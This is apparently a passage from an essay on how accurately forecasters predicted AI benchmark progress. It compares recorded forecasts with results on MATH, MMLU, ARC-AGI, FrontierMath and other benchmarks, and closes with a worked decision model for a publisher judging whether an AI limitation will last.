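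### What forecasters expected and what happened

The best way to find out whether people underestimate AI is to check their recorded forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 from the forecasting platform Hypermind. The table shows how the forecasters did after a year.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
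|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Steinhardt also paid a respected group of forecasters about $2,500 for a separate prediction, and they gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50.3% on MATH by 2026.

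The MATH forecast looked worse than it was because of luck. Google published the record score, from its Minerva model, on the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Forecasters can learn from such surprises. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for the following year by listing likely improvements, such as larger models and better training data, and estimating how much each would add. Scores reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within his expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

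A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three about benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

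The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was too cautious again at the end of 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed.

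That result is less dramatic than it first seems. A reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. But something similar happened in the spring, when the panel's median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey had closed.

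In late 2022 ChatGPT earned a D on the midterm exam for economist Bryan Caplan's labour economics course. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) argued that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise. He bet Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest exams by the end of January 2029. Barnett had bet against fast AI progress the year before.

Three months after the D, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three of his students had scored higher. He marked the exam himself and had a reason to be strict. Because GPT-4's training data might have included his blog post about the first attempt, he then gave it an exam from a course he had never taught. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got the highest mark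 in the class.

People who expect rapid progress have predicted benchmark scores better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score around the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
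| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by ten points on average. Someone who assumed scores would not change would have missed by 30. The largest miss was on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies not to publish high scores, because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny.

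These forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Although they were enthusiasts, they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the error. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

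### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Researchers have recently built benchmarks that were supposed to stay hard for years. The best models went from near-zero to high scores on three of them within about a year.

| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
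| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

The two ARC benchmarks come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them.

The scores in the table don't always come from the same test. Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Some of the apparent progress could come from these corrections. We can estimate a rough upper limit on their effect by assuming that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and that no model could get credit for them. A score of 5% on the whole set would then be about 9% on the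 sound problems, and the rise would still be almost 90 points.

For ARC-AGI-3 the set-up matters much more. A model needs surrounding software to pass it the state of the game and keep track of what it has tried. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. On the same day and the same games, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, so that is the one comparable with the 0.5% at launch. But 62.7% was not the limit of what AI could do on these games in September.

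Limits on computation have a similar effect. The foundation's 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 limited how much computation entrants could use, and the best entry scored about 24%. Commercial models without that limit had passed 50% by the end of the year.

Some benchmarks last much longer. On the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, where progress was slower than Hypermind's forecasters expected, the best score rose only from 66.6% in 2022 to about 74% in 2024. Researchers have long known that small changes to a picture can fool an image model, and improvements in other abilities didn't remove this weakness.

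### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record of more than 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

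AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility for the result. As in the 100-hour job, the tasks that AI hasn't taken over limit how much of the work disappears. A health service that had followed Hinton's advice would have started running short of radiologists in the early 2020s. It couldn't have recovered quickly, because training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school.

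Self-driving cars arrived late as well. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in 2012 that ordinary people would have them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it had expanded to only a few American cities.

Here the forecasters underestimated how reliable a car has to be. One person dies for roughly every 80 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no more deadly than that, a developer would need about 240 million miles without a death. A day of perfect driving in front of journalists shows that the technology can work, but it is almost no evidence that the cars are safe enough to sell.

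*AI 2027* is a more recent case. The AI Futures Project has already compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario puts two years away would take a little over three.

The scenario also moved faster than its writers thought likely. Wiblin explains that they expected AI to code better than any person about a year and a half later than it does in the scenario. They added another one to two years after correcting their model to account for improvements getting harder to find. The group has kept inviting people to record forecasts, most recently in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so others can grade this year's predictions too.

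On Metaculus, the expected date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. According to Wiblin, people had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also become good at messier jobs, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but they mostly didn't. By July 2026 the expected date had moved earlier again, to October 2032.

People can both overestimate and underestimate AI on the same task. In 2022 Scott Alexander bet that within three years image generators would follow complicated instructions, such as drawing a raven with a key in its mouth. He claimed victory after three months, but the judge disagreed. At the next test, in January 2024, traders on prediction markets gave him a 62% chance of winning. The judge accepted two of the five pictures, one too few, because the raven still had no key. Astral Codex Ten's *Now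 I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Alexander eventually won. Anyone who said in 2024 that AI couldn't draw the raven was right at the time, but the claim soon stopped being true.

### Whether people remember only the surprises

Journalists report when AI overcomes a limit but rarely report that a limit still holds, so these stories are as one-sided a sample as Alexander's list of slowdowns that forecasters called too early.

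Forecasts that people recorded in advance avoid this problem. The surveys and contests above contain 14 benchmark or olympiad forecasts with a known result: four from Hypermind's first year, four from the 2022 tournament, five from the 2025 survey and the one for LiveCodeBench Pro. Ten were too low, two were almost exactly right and two were too high. If forecasts were equally likely to miss in either direction, at least ten of the 12 misses would be too low only about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because MATH and MMLU each appear twice and one strong model can raise many scores at once.

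These forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The questions put to forecasters are still biased towards tasks that a computer can score, and they leave out most of what people do at work. The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu lost included a few tests that are harder for a computer to score. Three years later, AI had met the conditions on benchmarks and mathematics, but not the two about the physical world, which required a robot that could wash dishes and a Tesla that almost never made a serious mistake while driving itself.

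Assuming that nothing will change is also a good rule for most subjects. Across the 38 tournament questions resolved so far, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, such as a nuclear attack, or about quantities that change slowly. Experienced, sensible people may apply the same assumption to AI because it has worked well for them elsewhere.

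Caplan makes this kind of argument with his 95% figure. One of his readers replied that anyone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95% of the time and miss every one that changes the world. The figure is a reasonable starting point for a technology nobody knows anything about, but by January 2023 people knew a good deal about how quickly language models had been improving.

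### Whether forecasters expected a halt

In almost all of these cases, the typical forecaster expected AI to keep improving. Hypermind's forecasters thought the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 52% by 2025, but models reached that level three years earlier. The experts who predicted 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 also expected steady improvement.

Caplan expected progress but thought it would be slow. He says he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029. His bet fits that forecast, because if each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, or about 11%.

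The record is therefore evidence that people underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests. Hardly anyone who writes down a forecast predicts no progress at all, so the record isn't direct evidence about people who expect that. A forecast of no progress would have been even further off on nearly every benchmark here.

The two mistakes can lead to the same decision. Suppose that in 2023 one school board thought AI would never pass Caplan's exams and another thought it would take until 2029. Each could have signed a five-year contract that depended on AI failing those exams, and both would have regretted it within months.

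A more serious gap in the record is that all these forecasts come from years in which AI kept improving. If AI levels off, the people who have been too cautious so far will be right, however many surprises came before. A planner therefore has to consider the chance of a plateau separately from the chance that continued progress would remove a particular limit.

### How likely a limit is to last

Let *p* be the chance that AI levels off now and *q* the chance that, if it doesn't, progress removes the limit within two years. The limit lasts if AI levels off, or if AI keeps improving but still can't do the task:

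chance that the limit lasts = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

This simplifies to 1 − (1 − *p*)*q*. One possible starting point for *p* is the 22% chance that Lindy's Law gives for the trend ending within two years.

| Chance of a plateau (*p*) | *q* = 80% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 53% | 81% |
| 22% | 38% | 61% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

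If continued progress has an 80% chance of removing the limit (*q*) and the chance of a plateau is 22%, the limit has a 38% chance of lasting. Raising the chance of a plateau to 50% raises that figure to only 60%. As long as progress has any chance of removing the limit, a planner can be certain that the limit will last only if they are certain of a plateau.

The 22% is probably too high for this purpose. It covers a possible acceleration as well as a plateau that begins after 20 months, by which time AI may already have learned the task.

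Suppose a textbook publisher finds that AI makes mistakes in scientific diagrams. It can sign a two-year contract with illustrators for $100,000 or pay them per diagram. Paying per diagram would cost $150,000 if AI stays unreliable for both years, but only $60,000 if AI becomes good enough along the way. The contract has the lower expected cost if the chance that AI stays unreliable for both years is above 44%.

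At 38%, paying by the diagram has an expected cost of about $94,000, so the publisher should turn the contract down. At 60%, the expected cost is $114,000, so the publisher should sign. If the publisher assumed that AI would stay as it is, it would expect to pay $150,000 without the contract and would think signing saved $50,000.

The first of these decisions is a close call. With a 22% chance of a plateau, the decision changes if *q* falls below about 71%, and nobody can estimate *q* that precisely. The publisher could test today's models on diagrams that AI got wrong two years ago. If they get 15 out of 20 right, 75% is a reasonable first guess for *q*. The true value may be lower, because models have already overcome the easier problems and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to fix.

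If *q* is low, the answer changes and depends much less on the chance of a plateau. Suppose the publisher also pays people to visit schools, watch pupils use its books and notice where they get confused. AI is much less likely to take over that work within two years, so *q* might be 20%. The limit then has an 84% chance of lasting, and at the same prices a contract would save about $36,000 on average. The publisher should sign whether it puts the chance of a plateau at 5% or 50%.

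People who expect AI to keep improving and those who expect it to level off disagree about *p*. People who think that tests overstate practical ability disagree with both groups mainly about *q*, because a model can set records on every benchmark without producing diagrams that the publisher's editors can use unchecked. For the school visits, *q* is low whoever is right about the benchmarks, so the argument about a plateau makes almost no difference.

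A shorter contract can also change the answer. If AI has the same chance each year of overcoming the problem with diagrams, given that it hasn't already, a *q* of 80% over two years means about 55% over one. Lindy's Law gives a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within a year, so the limit has about a 52% chance of lasting the year. If the contract price and the other costs all halve, the publisher should sign for one year, even though it should refuse to sign for two.
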